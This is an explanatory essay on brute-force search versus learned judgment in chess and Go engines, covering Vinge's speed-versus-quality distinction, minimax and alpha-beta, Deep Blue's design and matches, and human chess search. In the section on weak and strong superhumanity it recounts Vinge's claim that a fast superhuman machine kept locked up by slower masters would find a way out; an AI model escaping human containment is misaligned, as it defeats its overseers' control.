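# Brute-force search and learned judgment in chess and Go engines

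## Faster minds, better minds and how game engines bear on them

A chess or Go engine is a computer program that takes a position and returns a move. Most engines combine search and judgment. Search means trying out moves and replies to see where they lead before choosing. Judgment means assessing a position without looking further ahead, by scoring how good it is and indicating which moves deserve attention. Engines have mixed the two in very different proportions. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 by examining over a hundred million positions a second and scoring them with a formula that people wrote by hand. In 2018, DeepMind's AlphaZero beat Stockfish, an engine much stronger than Deep Blue, while using a neural network to guide its search and examining about a thousandth as many positions as Stockfish. This contrast bears on the older and wider question of whether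 thinking faster makes a mind better.

### Weak and strong superhumanity

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, argued in *Technological Singularity* (1993) that a faster mind is not the same as a better one. He presented the essay at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center. The distinction comes up briefly in his argument that people could not keep a superhuman machine locked up. Imagine, he wrote, being shut in at home by masters who think a million times more slowly than you do. Over some years of your own time, you would surely find a way out. He called a human-level mind that runs faster "weak superhumanity". "Strong superhumanity" would be something beyond that, which he admitted he could not describe precisely. To illustrate the difference, he imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed, and he doubted that a thousand years of it would add up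 to any human insight.

The argument depends mostly on the example of the dog, which is an intuition. Vinge does not explain exactly what the dog lacks, and nobody can run the experiment.

Chess came into the argument five years later. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* describes how the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's ideas. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and in September 1998 an open discussion followed on the Extropians email list, a forum for people interested in radical technological change. When Hanson asked why progress would become so fast, Vinge answered partly that people now build devices that run simulations faster than brains can. Hal Finney (1998), a programmer, added that such simulations could also be larger and more detailed than a human mind can hold. His example was Deep Blue, "capable of looking at billions of chess positions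 with perfect accuracy".

It is not obvious which side of Vinge's line this puts the machine on. Finney meant Deep Blue as an example of something more than speed, but the extra size of a search comes mostly from speed. The computer's perfect accuracy is also limited to tracking where the pieces will stand after any sequence of moves. It still has to estimate how good the resulting position is. Elsewhere in the same post, Finney made a more careful claim with two conditions, only the second of which concerns speed. He thought it plausible that if computers had problem-solving heuristics as powerful as those of humans, and their total computing power then grew a thousandfold or a millionfold, their problem-solving ability would grow by a similar factor.

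Vinge returned to his distinction on 16 September, in a comment on a scenario by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that involved uploads, or human brains copied into software. He wrote that uploading in its most conservative form gives only weak superhumanity, because only the clock rate changes, and said the uploads would not become much greater within themselves, although outsiders would still see a form of superhumanity. He was not answering Finney, and his comment does not mention Deep Blue.

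Two days later, the list discussed a scenario of Eliezer Yudkowsky's in which computers take over the research that makes computers faster, so that each doubling of speed takes half as long as the one before (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). Yudkowsky called this projection pessimistic because it assumed that only speed improved, and asked what would happen if the quality of thought improved too. Hanson replied that it was not clear what improvements in "quality" scale as, so there was not much to discuss. His objection was reasonable, since speed is measured in operations per second but quality of thought had no unit. Game engines are useful here because quality of play in chess and Go does have a unit, though it covers only those games, and programmers can change the amount of search without changing the engine's judgment, or the reverse.

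### The game tree and minimax

A game tree is the branching set of positions that can arise from the current position, which is the root. Each legal move leads to a new position, and each reply leads to another. The positions where the program stops searching are the leaves. Programmers measure depth in plies, where a ply is one move by one player.

Claude Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) set out the scheme that chess programs followed for decades. Chess involves no chance or hidden information, and its rules force every game to end, so every position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw if both sides play perfectly. A machine could in principle find out which by following every line of play to its end and working backwards. Shannon showed that this is hopeless in practice. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so there are roughly a thousand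 possibilities for one move by each side and about 10¹²⁰ for a game of 40 moves. A machine that examined one line per microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move.

So the program has to stop early and estimate. Shannon proposed doing this with an evaluation function, a rule that scores a position. His example counts 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. It takes off half a point for each pawn with certain structural weaknesses, adds a tenth of a point for each legal move available, and subtracts the same sum for the opponent. If White has a rook where Black has a bishop and a pawn, White's score is +1. If White also has ten more legal moves than Black, the score rises to +2. Shannon described the half-point and tenth-point values as his own rough guesses.

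The minimax rule turns such scores into a choice of move. In Shannon's small example, White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each, giving nine leaves. Black will choose the reply with the lowest score. The lowest score is +1 after White's first move, −7 after the second, and −6 after the third. White therefore plays the first move and expects +1. In a deeper tree, the program works back from the leaves to the root in the same way, taking the minimum wherever Black is to move and the maximum wherever White is.

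The search relies on the scores at the leaves, which can be badly wrong. Shannon pointed out that his formula means little in the middle of an exchange: just after White captures a queen, the count shows White a queen ahead, even if Black is about to recapture. Programs therefore extend the search through captures and similar moves until the position is quiet, but this doesn't catch every error. *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning* (Marsland, 1986) gives an example in which a bishop attacks Black's queen and Black cannot save it. Black can, however, push four pawns in turn into the bishop's path. Each push loses a pawn and delays the loss of the queen by two plies, so an eight-ply search may show Black keeping the queen and losing only four pawns. Programmers call this the horizon effect. A slightly deeper search would reveal the loss, as would an evaluation function that could recognise a doomed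 queen.

### Alpha-beta and the price of depth

The alpha-beta method gets the same answer as minimax but evaluates fewer leaves, because it skips moves that can no longer affect the choice. In Shannon's tree, suppose the program has finished with White's first move and found it worth +1. If the first reply it tries to the second move scores −7, that move can be worth at most −7, whatever the other two replies score, so the program skips them. If it then tries the −6 reply to the third move first, it skips two more leaves and evaluates only five of the nine in total.

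If the program takes White's moves in the opposite order, with the −7 move first, then the −6 move, then the +1 move, each turns out better than the last, so the program can't skip anything and has to score all nine leaves. The saving comes entirely from trying good moves early, which is a form of judgment within a method that people usually call brute force.

Marsland reports the general result, which Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore proved. If every position offers W moves, the search goes D plies deep and the program always tries the best move first, the number of leaves it must score is

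W^⌈D/2⌉ + W^⌊D/2⌋ − 1

where the brackets round half the depth up and down to a whole number. For Shannon's tree this gives 3 + 3 − 1 = 5. For chess Marsland uses an average of 35 moves per position, a little more than Shannon's 30. Twelve plies then make 35¹², or about 3.4 × 10¹⁸ lines, and perfect alpha-beta cuts this to 2 × 35⁶ − 1, or about 3.7 × 10⁹. A machine that scored a hundred million positions a second would need about a thousand years for the larger number and 37 seconds for the smaller one. Perfect ordering is of course an ideal (a program that always knew the best move would have no reason to search), but *Analysis of Alpha-Beta Pruning* notes that real chess programs come close to it.

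Perfect pruning roughly doubles the depth a machine can search with a given amount of work, but the tree still grows exponentially. Each further ply multiplies the work by about 6 on average (the square root of 35), so a machine ten times as fast searches only about 1.3 plies deeper, and one a hundred times as fast about 2.6.

Vinge considered something similar in his 1998 replies, in a passage about how machine intelligence might fail to arrive. He imagined analysts in 2050 explaining the failure by "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", the idea that software's effectiveness grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. He did not claim that this was true, and he conceded that he had no measure of effectiveness. Search depth under alpha-beta does grow logarithmically with hardware power. Only experiments can show how much each extra ply improves play, and therefore whether playing strength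 grows this way too.

### Full-width and selective programs

Shannon distinguished two kinds of chess program. A Type A program considers every variation down to a set depth, which is usually called full-width or brute-force search. The Chess Programming Wiki's *Type B Strategy* quotes his paper on the two improvements he wanted in a Type B program. The program should follow forceful variations as far as possible and evaluate only settled positions, and it should choose which variations to explore so that it doesn't waste time on pointless ones.

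Shannon preferred Type B. According to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Type A Strategy*, he expected Type A to be slow and weak because the number of lines grows so quickly with depth. Alpha-beta pruning, which reduces that number, was not yet available to him. Early programmers mostly agreed with him, and the Chess Programming Wiki's *Claude Shannon* dates the reversal to the 1970s, when faster machines and better pruning made Type A programs stronger. Belle, a chess computer that Ken Thompson and Joe Condon developed at Bell Laboratories, came out of this change. By 1980 it had special circuits that let it examine 160,000 positions a second. The Computer History Museum's *Brute Force vs Knowledge* reports that in 1982 Belle, which cost $17,000, beat a program running on a $10 million supercomputer.

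The early selective programs were not good at choosing which moves to discard. If a program discards a good move at the second ply, running faster will not recover it. Marsland advised programmers to avoid most methods of discarding unpromising moves because they were unreliable and had no theoretical basis. He also reported that programs in 1986 searched full-width for the first few plies and then narrowed the search as it went deeper. Since these programs combined full-width and selective search, Shannon's two types are better understood as ends of a range than as separate categories.

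The same weakness can appear in modern programs with far better judgment. Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021), in *Chess AI*, tested two engines on a famous endgame puzzle with a forced checkmate 15 moves deep. Stockfish uses alpha-beta search with many shortcuts. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, uses a neural network to steer a much narrower search. Stockfish found the winning first move after about 24 minutes on an ordinary processor. Leela had not found it after searching 60 million positions, 92.5% of which followed from a single wrong move. When the researchers played the right first move for it, Leela found the checkmate after 5.5 million positions, whereas Stockfish needed about 500 million.

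That last pair of numbers was counted after a hint had removed the exact mistake Leela made, so the neural network's apparent advantage in efficiency, roughly ninetyfold, is misleading when quoted alone. The numbers also come from a single, very unusual puzzle, so they are little evidence of which engine is stronger in ordinary play. They do show how much a count of positions can leave out.

### Measuring strength

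For strength in ordinary play the standard measure is the Elo rating, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess players. It turns a difference between two ratings into an expected score, where a win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. If one player's rating is higher by d points, that player's expected share of the points is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A rating lead of 400 gives an expected score of 10/11, or ten game points for each one conceded. The inverse formula converts a match score E into a rating difference, d = 400 × log₁₀(E / (1 − E)). An engine that scores 80% wins four game points for each one it concedes, so its rating lead is 400 × log₁₀ 4, or about 241. A score of 60% corresponds to a lead of about 70. A score of 100% gives no finite difference, so a clean sweep shows only that the gap is large.

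An engine's rating depends on its hardware and time per move. Most games between very strong chess engines end in draws, which pulls scores towards 50% and makes the rating gap look small even when one engine finds noticeably better moves.

### Three ways search and judgment could combine

Shannon's paper covers both extremes, perfect judgment and unlimited search. In the game of Nim, where players take matches from piles, a simple sum in binary arithmetic shows exactly which positions are lost. A program that uses this sum needs to look only one move ahead to play perfectly, and Shannon mentions that somebody had built such a machine. In chess, a program that could follow every line to the end of the game would need no judgment beyond the rule for checkmate. Either perfect judgment or unlimited search is therefore enough on its own. It is still an open question what happens with the amounts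 of each that real machines can reach, and there are three broad possibilities.

Search and judgment might each be enough alone for top play. They might be substitutes, so that an engine with less of one can compensate with more of the other. Or they might be complements, each making the other more useful.

| | If search is cut | If judgment improves | Value of extra search to an engine with better judgment |
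|---|---|---|---|
| Separate routes | An engine that is strong through judgment loses almost nothing | An engine that is strong through deep search gains almost nothing | Close to zero |
| Substitutes | Strength falls, and better judgment can restore it | Strength rises, or stays level with less search | Smaller than for an engine with worse judgment |
| Complements | The engine with the best judgment loses the most | The engine with the deepest search gains the most | Larger than for an engine with worse judgment |

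The last column distinguishes substitutes from complements. A well-informed engine can match a fast one with fewer positions whether judgment replaces search or complements it. If they are complements, judgment makes each examined position more useful, so the engine needs fewer of them to reach a given strength. AlphaZero's win with a thousandth of the positions is compatible with both readings.

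Testing whether search and judgment are substitutes or complements takes four measurements of playing strength, two for an engine with a crude evaluation function and two for an engine with a good one, each before and after an increase in search. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten times more search adds 200 Elo points to the crude engine. If the same increase adds 100 points to the good engine, search and judgment are substitutes. If it adds 300, they are complements. Search might complement judgment at shallow depths and start to replace it at greater ones. In chess, frequent draws near the top will also shrink the gains of strong engines, whatever the underlying relation is.

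Each possibility implies something different about Vinge's dog. If the routes are separate, a crude mind that is fast enough can reach the same result through speed alone, by a method that a wiser mind would not use. If they are substitutes, speed and quality are still different things, but enough speed can make up for low quality, and the dog is not fast enough. If they are complements, speed helps a poor mind little and a good mind a great deal, which comes closest to Vinge's intuition. Vinge made a suggestion in that spirit in his 1993 essay. He noted that chess programs could already beat almost all humans, and proposed letting teams of a human and a computer into tournaments to see whether a person could use that power to get something better still.

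### Why the test is imperfect

Deep Blue judged positions with a hand-written formula, which made it unlike a speeded-up human. A grandmaster who thought a million times faster would still have a grandmaster's judgment, with far longer to apply it to every position. The closest equivalent to weak superhumanity among game engines is a single engine given more time or a faster processor, with its judgment unchanged. A comparison of Deep Blue with AlphaZero varies the judgment, but also the hardware, the search method and twenty years of programming practice.

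Speed and judgment are also hard to separate, because a program that learns by playing against itself can play more games on a faster computer. Some of the judgment it shows in a match therefore comes from speed during training. The thought experiment about the dog would be different if the dog could learn this way.

The narrowness of board games probably helps both search and learned judgment. The rules give a program an exact simulator of the game, with a short list of legal moves and an undisputed result. Even a poor evaluation function leads to perfect play if the search reaches the end of the game, but speed comes with no such guarantee in science or politics, where nobody can list the moves. Learned judgment benefits because a program can play millions of practice games, each with a known result. An Elo rating measures quality at only one game, so Hanson's complaint that quality of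 thought has no scale still holds for minds in general.

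## Deep Blue's fast search and hand-built evaluation

Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed Deep Blue's chips, wanted to try something close to Vinge's thought experiment. One of his original goals in the 1980s was to see what would happen if a chess machine of Belle's class ran, say, a thousand times faster (Hsu, 1999). The machine that beat the world champion in 1997 was nearly 800 times as fast as Belle, but it was not quite the experiment he had planned, because he and his colleagues had also rebuilt its evaluation of positions.

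### From Belle to Deep Blue

Belle had already shown how much speed special hardware could add. It began as an ordinary program that examined about 200 positions a second, according to the Chess Programming Wiki, and custom circuits raised this to about 160,000. Marsh's *In 1983, This Bell Labs Computer Was the First Machine to Become a Chess Master* describes Belle's three main parts: a move generator, a circuit that evaluated the board, and a memory that made the evaluation more efficient. Belle searched eight plies deep by 1978 and became a chess master in 1983.

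Hsu started his own machine at Carnegie Mellon University in 1985, using a refined version of Belle's move generator that fitted on one chip. It grew into Deep Thought, which examined about 700,000 positions a second. In 1988 it became the first machine to beat a grandmaster (a holder of chess's highest title) in tournament play. Hsu and his colleague Murray Campbell joined IBM in 1989. That October, the world champion, Garry Kasparov, easily beat Deep Thought in an exhibition match in New York.

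Hsu, Campbell and Hoane (1995), in *Deep Blue System Overview*, estimated how much faster than Deep Thought a machine would have to be to match Kasparov. His rating was about 350 points higher than Deep Thought's, and they added another 200 because he had studied all of its games. Based on experiments in which Belle played itself at different depths, they assumed that each extra ply would add about 200 points, so closing the 550-point gap would take three more plies. Each ply required six times the work, so Deep Thought's speed of 700,000 positions a second would have to increase by a factor of 6³, to roughly 150 million.

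Deep Blue averaged 126 million in the longer searches of the 1997 match, so the forecast looks remarkably good. But it assumed that only depth would change. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, list the machines in the series, and the evaluation grew along with the speed:

| Machine | First played | Chess processors | Positions per second | Groups of evaluation features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
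| ChipTest | 1986 | 1 | 50,000 | 1 |
| Deep Thought | 1988 | 2–6 | 700,000–2 million | 4 |
| Deep Thought 2 | 1991 | 14–24 | 4–7 million | 4 |
| Deep Blue, first version | 1996 | 216 | 50–100 million | 32 |
| Deep Blue, second version | 1997 | 480 | 100–200 million | 38 |

A feature is anything about a position that the machine can recognise and score, such as a trapped knight. The same 1995 paper also contains a bolder guess, that eight of the new chips might conceivably be enough against an unprepared Kasparov. The chips were about half as fast as the team expected, and in 1996 a machine with 216 of them lost to him.

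### One move through the machine

The 1997 machine consisted of 30 linked IBM computers, each controlling 16 chess chips. One computer, the master, directed the other 29, the workers. Once the game had left the team's prepared openings, the master began each of Deep Blue's turns by calculating how much each evaluation feature should be worth in the current position and loading those values onto the chips. It then searched repeatedly, starting at a small depth and going slightly deeper each time. It ran the first few searches alone because they were too small to be worth sharing.

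In Hsu's description of a 12-ply search, the master computer explores the first four plies, which multiplies the number of positions by about a thousand. The 30 computers divide these positions among themselves and search four plies further, multiplying the number by another thousand. The chips search the last four plies. The ordinary computers therefore handle less than 1% of all the positions but control two-thirds of the search depth.

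Each chip's move generator is an electronic chessboard, a square of 64 cells in which each piece sends signals along the lines it attacks. The circuit tries captures first, starting with low-value pieces that can take high-value ones, so that alpha-beta search examines likely good moves early. When the chip reaches its set depth, it continues to search captures and certain checks before scoring the position.

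The scoring has two stages. A fast evaluation takes one clock cycle and mostly adds up the values of the pieces, adjusted for the squares they stand on. This is often enough, because a full-width search spends much of its time in absurd positions. Hsu estimates that one side is ahead by more than a pawn in 60–90% of the positions in a typical 12-ply search. If White has lost a queen for nothing, the details of White's pawn structure hardly matter. Only about 15% of positions need the slow evaluation, which scans the board one column at a time and takes 11 cycles.

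The chip reports only whether the position is better or worse than a test value, which is all that alpha-beta needs for most moves. When the worker needs an exact score, it repeats the search with other test values. The workers combine these answers by the minimax rule and return their results to the master, which compares the moves available in the actual game. When it reaches its time target, the master normally plays the best move found so far. If that move's score has just dropped sharply, it keeps searching, using at most about a third of the time left on its clock.

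During the 1997 match, Deep Blue averaged 126 million positions a second in searches longer than a minute, and its highest sustained speed was 330 million. It typically searched about 100 million a second in positions with long forcing sequences and nearly 200 million in quieter ones. Campbell and colleagues estimate from the match's timing data that a three-minute search reached a full-width depth of 12.2 plies on average.

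These speeds were well below the roughly one billion positions a second that 480 chips could in principle have examined, so most of the chips must have been idle much of the time. Alpha-beta search is hard to divide among chips because its savings depend on knowing how good the first move is before starting on the others. Forcing lines also made some jobs far larger than others, and the master became a bottleneck. Campbell and colleagues estimated from indirect evidence that the whole system was about 8% efficient in tactical positions and 12% in quiet ones. At those rates, 480 chips would finish a search only about 38 to 58 times as fast as one chip.

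### Following forced lines

A strong player can calculate much further than 12 plies when the moves are forced. The team saw this when Deep Thought lost a correspondence match to Mike Valvo, who had clearly searched much deeper than the machine. They concluded that no conceivable machine would be fast enough to match that depth by searching every line equally far. So they wanted a full-width search to a reasonable minimum depth, to guard against simple errors, and much deeper searches along forcing lines.

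A check or a threat of checkmate may leave the opponent only one sensible reply. Such a pair of moves adds few new possibilities, so the program can look beyond it with little extra work. But extending the search after every forced reply would make it practically endless, so Deep Blue's team limited the extensions with a system of credits, kept separately for each side along each line of play. A forced move gave its side credit in steps of a quarter of a ply, with more credit for more forcing situations. When a side's credit passed a limit of 2, the program converted the excess into extra depth, so a credit of 2.5 added one ply and 3.25 added two. The program subtracted the credit it used from both sides, which kept the search from growing out of control in lines where both sides faced forced moves.

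The program needed extra searches to find out which moves were forced. It checked whether a move was much better than all the alternatives. It also let one side skip a turn, because a side that quickly loses after passing must be facing a threat.

Campbell and colleagues examined how far the search followed forcing lines, using a smaller version of the machine and two positions from the 1997 match. At a nominal depth of 12 plies, they estimated that the longest lines reached between 29 and 40 plies. Following these lines reduced the full-width depth by about two plies. Searching two plies deeper takes about 35 times as much work, so on this rough estimate, the machine needed only about 3% of its effort to complete the 12 plies and spent the rest on forcing lines.

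### Eight thousand features

Deep Blue's chips could recognise about 8,000 patterns, each with its own value, and the evaluation of a position was essentially the sum of the values of the patterns present. The basic design, with its fast and slow stages, came from Belle, as the Computer History Museum notes.

Rooks give a good idea of the detail. A rook moves in straight lines and is strongest on a file (a column of the board) that no pawns obstruct. For each file, and for White and Black separately, the chip checked:

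- whether an enemy pawn stood on the file (2 possibilities)
- how well the enemy guarded that pawn or, if there was none, the far end of the file (4)
- whether the rook's own side had a pawn there (2)
- how many rooks that side had in front of its own pawns (3)
- how close the file was to the centre (4)

This makes 2 × 4 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 192 combinations, each with a value in a table. The chip looked up the value and added it to the total score. If the file ran close to the enemy king, the chip also multiplied the value by a factor between 0.5 and 2 and included the result in its assessment of king safety. King safety counted for less as pieces left the board, so Deep Blue tended to exchange pieces when its own king was in more danger than its opponent's.

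The team then added exceptions. A pawn that can capture an enemy pawn may soon leave its file, so the chip treated it as half transparent and gave a rook behind it about half the value of an open file. Campbell and colleagues say this feature was critically important in the second game of the 1997 match, which Deep Blue won.

The 8,000 total includes the 192 entries for each colour, so it reflects how finely the tables are divided more than how many separate ideas about chess they contain. The 38 groups are probably a better guide to that. People chose most of the values by hand, and not always well. The team used an automatic method to check the weights for the pawns that shelter the king, found that the hand-set values were systematically too low, and raised them before the 1997 match.

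Putting the evaluation on a chip also removed a trade-off between speed and judgment that other programmers faced. In ordinary software, a new feature takes time to compute and may slow the search so much that the program plays worse. Deep Blue's chips took a fixed time to evaluate a position, however many features the designers had included. Hsu estimated that an ordinary computer could need up to 40,000 instructions to do the chip's work on a single position. He thought that Deep Blue's evaluation was probably more complicated than any in the published literature on computer chess.

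### How far the label "brute force" fits

Deep Blue is, with good reason, the standard example of brute-force search. It searched full-width to a minimum depth and examined an enormous number of positions. However, most of its effort probably went into selective extensions, and its designers prioritized chess knowledge over speed.

Campbell and colleagues write that after the 1996 defeat they decided the machine's search was acceptable and spent "the vast majority of our time" on a new evaluation. The number of features rose from about 6,400 to more than 8,000. Many of the additions addressed mistakes the machine had made against Kasparov or in test games against Joel Benjamin, a grandmaster who advised the team. The team left the code that divided the search among the processors largely alone, though Hsu believed that more work on the software could have made the machine two to four times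 as fast.

It is unclear how much strength the work on the evaluation added, because the team also switched to faster chips and more than doubled their number between the matches, which roughly doubled the machine's overall speed. Campbell and colleagues do not say how much each change contributed. They attribute the victory to the large search capacity, the uneven search and the complex evaluation together, with smaller contributions from other parts.

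In early 1997, a hardware bug cut the speed of a single Deep Blue chip to between 7% and 14% of normal, making it about as fast as the best commercial chess program on a PC. The slowed chip played ten games against two leading commercial programs and won them all. Hsu calculated with about 95% confidence that it was at least 200 rating points stronger than they were. Since the speeds were similar, the advantage must have come from the chip's evaluation and the way it directed its search.

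Hsu warned against treating this as a measure of the chip's real strength, because the chip kept exploiting the same serious positional weaknesses in its opponents. That makes the rating estimate less informative, but it supports the case for judgment, since the commercial programs were losing because of gaps in how they evaluated positions.

### Two matches of six games

Kasparov won the February 1996 match 4–2. The score was level after four games, and he won the last two. According to Hsu, Kasparov had found the machine's weaknesses, which could not be repaired during the match. Hsu compares this with a 1984 match between David Levy, an international master, and Cray Blitz, a program running on a supercomputer. The two were similarly strong, but Levy exploited weaknesses typical of computers and won 4–0.

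In May 1997, Deep Blue beat Kasparov 3.5–2.5, with two wins, three draws and one loss. Kasparov had studied all of Deep Thought's games before the 1989 match, but the new version of Deep Blue had played no games before it met him, so he had none to study. The team could now adjust the weight of each feature from software and did so between games, so some of the judgment Kasparov faced was human judgment added during the match.

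A score of 3.5 out of 6 corresponds to a rating lead of about 58 points. Hsu gives Deep Blue's performance as about 2875 against Kasparov's rating of around 2815, and adds that nobody could take this too seriously after six games. If two equally strong players draw half of their games, each has about a 39% chance of scoring at least 3.5 in a six-game match. Under similar assumptions, a player 100 points weaker still has about a 10% chance. The match is therefore good evidence that Deep Blue played at roughly Kasparov's level, but not that it was better.

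Deep Blue Jr., a version with 24 chips, won more than three points for each one it lost against the grandmasters working on the project, whose ratings averaged in the high 2500s. Hsu inferred a rating above 2700, which would place it among the top ten players in the world. These were practice games, but they make it a little less likely that the full machine's result was a fluke.

### How people search

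Popular accounts of the match credited Kasparov with examining two or three positions a second. Psychologists have usually found much lower rates, at least for positions that players report.

In the classic study, published in 1946, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players to think aloud while choosing a move. The best grandmasters noticed good moves quickly, but they did not search noticeably deeper or examine more positions than much weaker players, and they seldom considered more than 100 continuations.

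Gobet (1998), in *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited*, repeated the experiment with 48 Swiss players and one of de Groot's positions. Before choosing a move, masters mentioned 58 positions on average, and players two classes below them mentioned 57 but chose reliably worse moves. The masters considered about half as many first moves, 3.2 against 6.5, and looked deeper, averaging 5.0 plies against 2.9 for the weakest group. They mentioned 4.8 positions a minute, about 4% of a rate of two a second. The players may have examined other positions without mentioning them.

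The psychologist Dennis Holding objected that de Groot's study was too small to detect modest differences in search. Another problem, as *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* (Chassy and Gobet, 2011) explains, is that de Groot mostly compared grandmasters with players who were already far above average.

Campitelli and Gobet (2004) used more complex positions and found that stronger players searched deeper, faster and more extensively. The figures for strong masters were sometimes ten times those in earlier studies, which led Campitelli and Gobet to conclude that previous work had "vastly underestimated" how much experts can search. They proposed that experts rely mainly on familiar patterns in simple positions or under time pressure, but calculate extensively in difficult positions when they have enough time. Russek and colleagues (2025) likewise found that players spend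 longer on moves for which extra calculation is more useful.

In *Expertise in complex decision making* (2011), Connors, Burns and Campitelli tested 22 players, including six grandmasters. The strongest players searched faster than the others, and players at all levels searched much faster than those in earlier studies, but the results supported de Groot's overall conclusions. In 2023, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, still called it a matter of debate whether skilled people plan more steps ahead than novices.

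Two positions a second therefore looks high if it means positions a player consciously works through. Even ten times the average rate of Gobet's masters would be less than one a second.

### What speed made up for

If Kasparov examined two positions a second, he would have looked at 360 in three minutes, while Deep Blue, at its average speed, would have looked at about 23 billion. With only 360 positions, Deep Blue could not have completed even a three-ply full-width search, which takes more than 1,200 leaves with perfect alpha-beta pruning, and it would have had no realistic chance against him. Kasparov must have learned far more from each position, by choosing better ones to examine and understanding them better, and Deep Blue compensated by examining tens of millions of times as many.

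So playing chess at the champion's level does not require the champion's judgment. How search and judgment combine is less clear. Two very different mixtures reached about the same strength, which would be expected if search and judgment were substitutes, but also if they were separate routes to strength. The slowed chip's heavy wins over programs of similar speed are some evidence against separate routes, because they would be unlikely if an engine that relied on search had little to gain from better judgment. Neither result shows whether good judgment makes extra speed more or less useful, which is the test for complements.

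Human judgment in chess also draws heavily on other people's search. Chassy and Gobet estimate that masters have memorised about 100,000 opening moves, and call this knowledge compiled search because it condenses decades of analysis into moves a player can learn. Grandmasters similarly prepared an opening book of about 4,000 positions for Deep Blue, and a database of 700,000 games nudged it towards moves that strong players had favoured.

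The 1996 match is the clearest sign that speed did not make up for everything, because Deep Blue examined at least 50 million positions a second and still lost to Kasparov, who examined perhaps two. In *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*, his conference slides on the 1997 machine, Hsu called search speed apparently necessary for beating Kasparov but added that speed alone might not be enough. His original question about Belle remained open because no machine with Belle's evaluation and Deep Blue's speed ever played the world champion.

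## Why fast search fell short in Go before 2016

Ten years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, Hsu proposed in *Cracking Go* (IEEE Spectrum, 2007) using the same brute-force method on Go, which computers still played badly. He forecast that it could produce a machine of world-champion strength within another ten years. The leading Go programmers of the time dismissed brute force for good reasons.

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19 × 19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty intersections next to a group are its liberties. A player captures an opposing group by filling its last liberty, then removes its stones. Players may not leave their own group without liberties unless the move captures something. Each player's final score is the number of empty intersections they control plus the number of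 stones they have captured.

### Depth explains only part of the failure

Go offers far more moves per turn than the 35 or so of chess. Estimates run from about 200, which is Hsu's figure, to more than 250, which Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014) give in IEEE Spectrum's *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?*

In three minutes, Deep Blue could search about 2.3 × 10¹⁰ positions, enough to look 12 plies ahead in chess with perfect alpha-beta pruning. With the same pruning, that many positions would cover only eight plies of Go. At 250 moves per position, eight plies require searching 7.8 × 10⁹ leaf positions, and nine require nearly 10¹².

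Losing four plies is serious, but Belle played chess at master level with a search of about eight. Go programs were much weaker. Amateur Go ranks count down through the kyu grades and then up through the dan grades, and each rank is worth roughly one handicap stone, an extra stone the weaker player places before the game starts. According to *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go*, the strongest older programs ranked at 6 kyu on a popular Go server, six ranks below first dan. The University of Alberta's *Computer Go Game Records* lists a game in which one of them, The Many Faces of Go, took nine handicap stones against a professional and lost by 367 points, more than the number of points on the board.

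Eight plies cover less of a Go game than of a chess game, because a Go game lasts 200 to 350 moves, and an early stone can affect the result hundreds of moves later. The 9 × 9 board that beginners use gives a fairer comparison with chess. Rémi Coulom, a French computer scientist, pointed out in *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2006) that 9 × 9 Go has fewer possible positions than chess and a similar number of legal moves per turn. Programs using chess methods still failed to beat experienced players on that board. The comparison is imperfect because small-board programs never had hardware like Deep Blue's, but the size of the tree can hardly have been the main obstacle.

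### Whether a group will live

Suppose twelve white stones form a closed ring around three empty points in a row, and Black has surrounded the ring from outside. If White plays on the middle point, two separate empty points remain inside. Black can't play on either, because a black stone there would have no liberties and White's group would still have one, so the group is safe for the rest of the game. If Black takes the middle point first, White can no longer make two separate spaces, and Black can eventually capture all twelve stones. Players call the group alive in the first case and dead in the second.

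The two boards differ by a single stone, but the outcomes are 28 points apart. White either keeps two points of territory or gives Black 26, twelve for captured stones and fourteen for empty points. Counting the stones on the board would not reveal this difference.

A programmer could easily write a rule for this one shape, but real groups enclose irregular spaces, often with stones of both colours inside. White can also escape by capturing one of the black groups that form the surrounding wall. The program usually has to search to find out whether a group will survive. Hsu estimated that this could mean examining between 1,000 and 1,000,000 positions for one group, and that a typical game might have more than ten such problems on the board at once. If they all interacted, the total could multiply to something like a million to the tenth power positions.

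Chess programs can search through captures until the position is quiet and then count the pieces. Coulom noted that most Go positions remain unsettled even when no capture is available, so a program has no natural place to stop and count. Counting territory is also unreliable, because a player who is behind in territory often has better prospects elsewhere. The best handwritten evaluations judged positions at a beginner's level, according to *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go*.

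A program could run a full life-and-death search at every leaf, but it would then lose the depth it had gained from speed. At Deep Blue's speed, it would complete only five plies of Go in three minutes if each of these searches examined 1,000 positions, and only two if each examined a million.

### Hsu's case for brute force

Hsu knew about these difficulties but thought engineers could get around them. He based part of his argument on the history of chess. In the late 1970s, a full-width program from Northwestern University won a tournament against players rated about 400 points above its usual level, just by running on a supercomputer. In later measurements, each extra ply added 200 to 300 points.

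He described Deep Blue's method as a "substitution of search for judgment". He wrote that its evaluation of a single position was probably no better than a middling amateur's, and that the machine made up for this by evaluating 200 million positions a second. A complicated formula can still be mediocre, so this doesn't contradict his earlier remark that the evaluation was more complicated than anything in the published literature.

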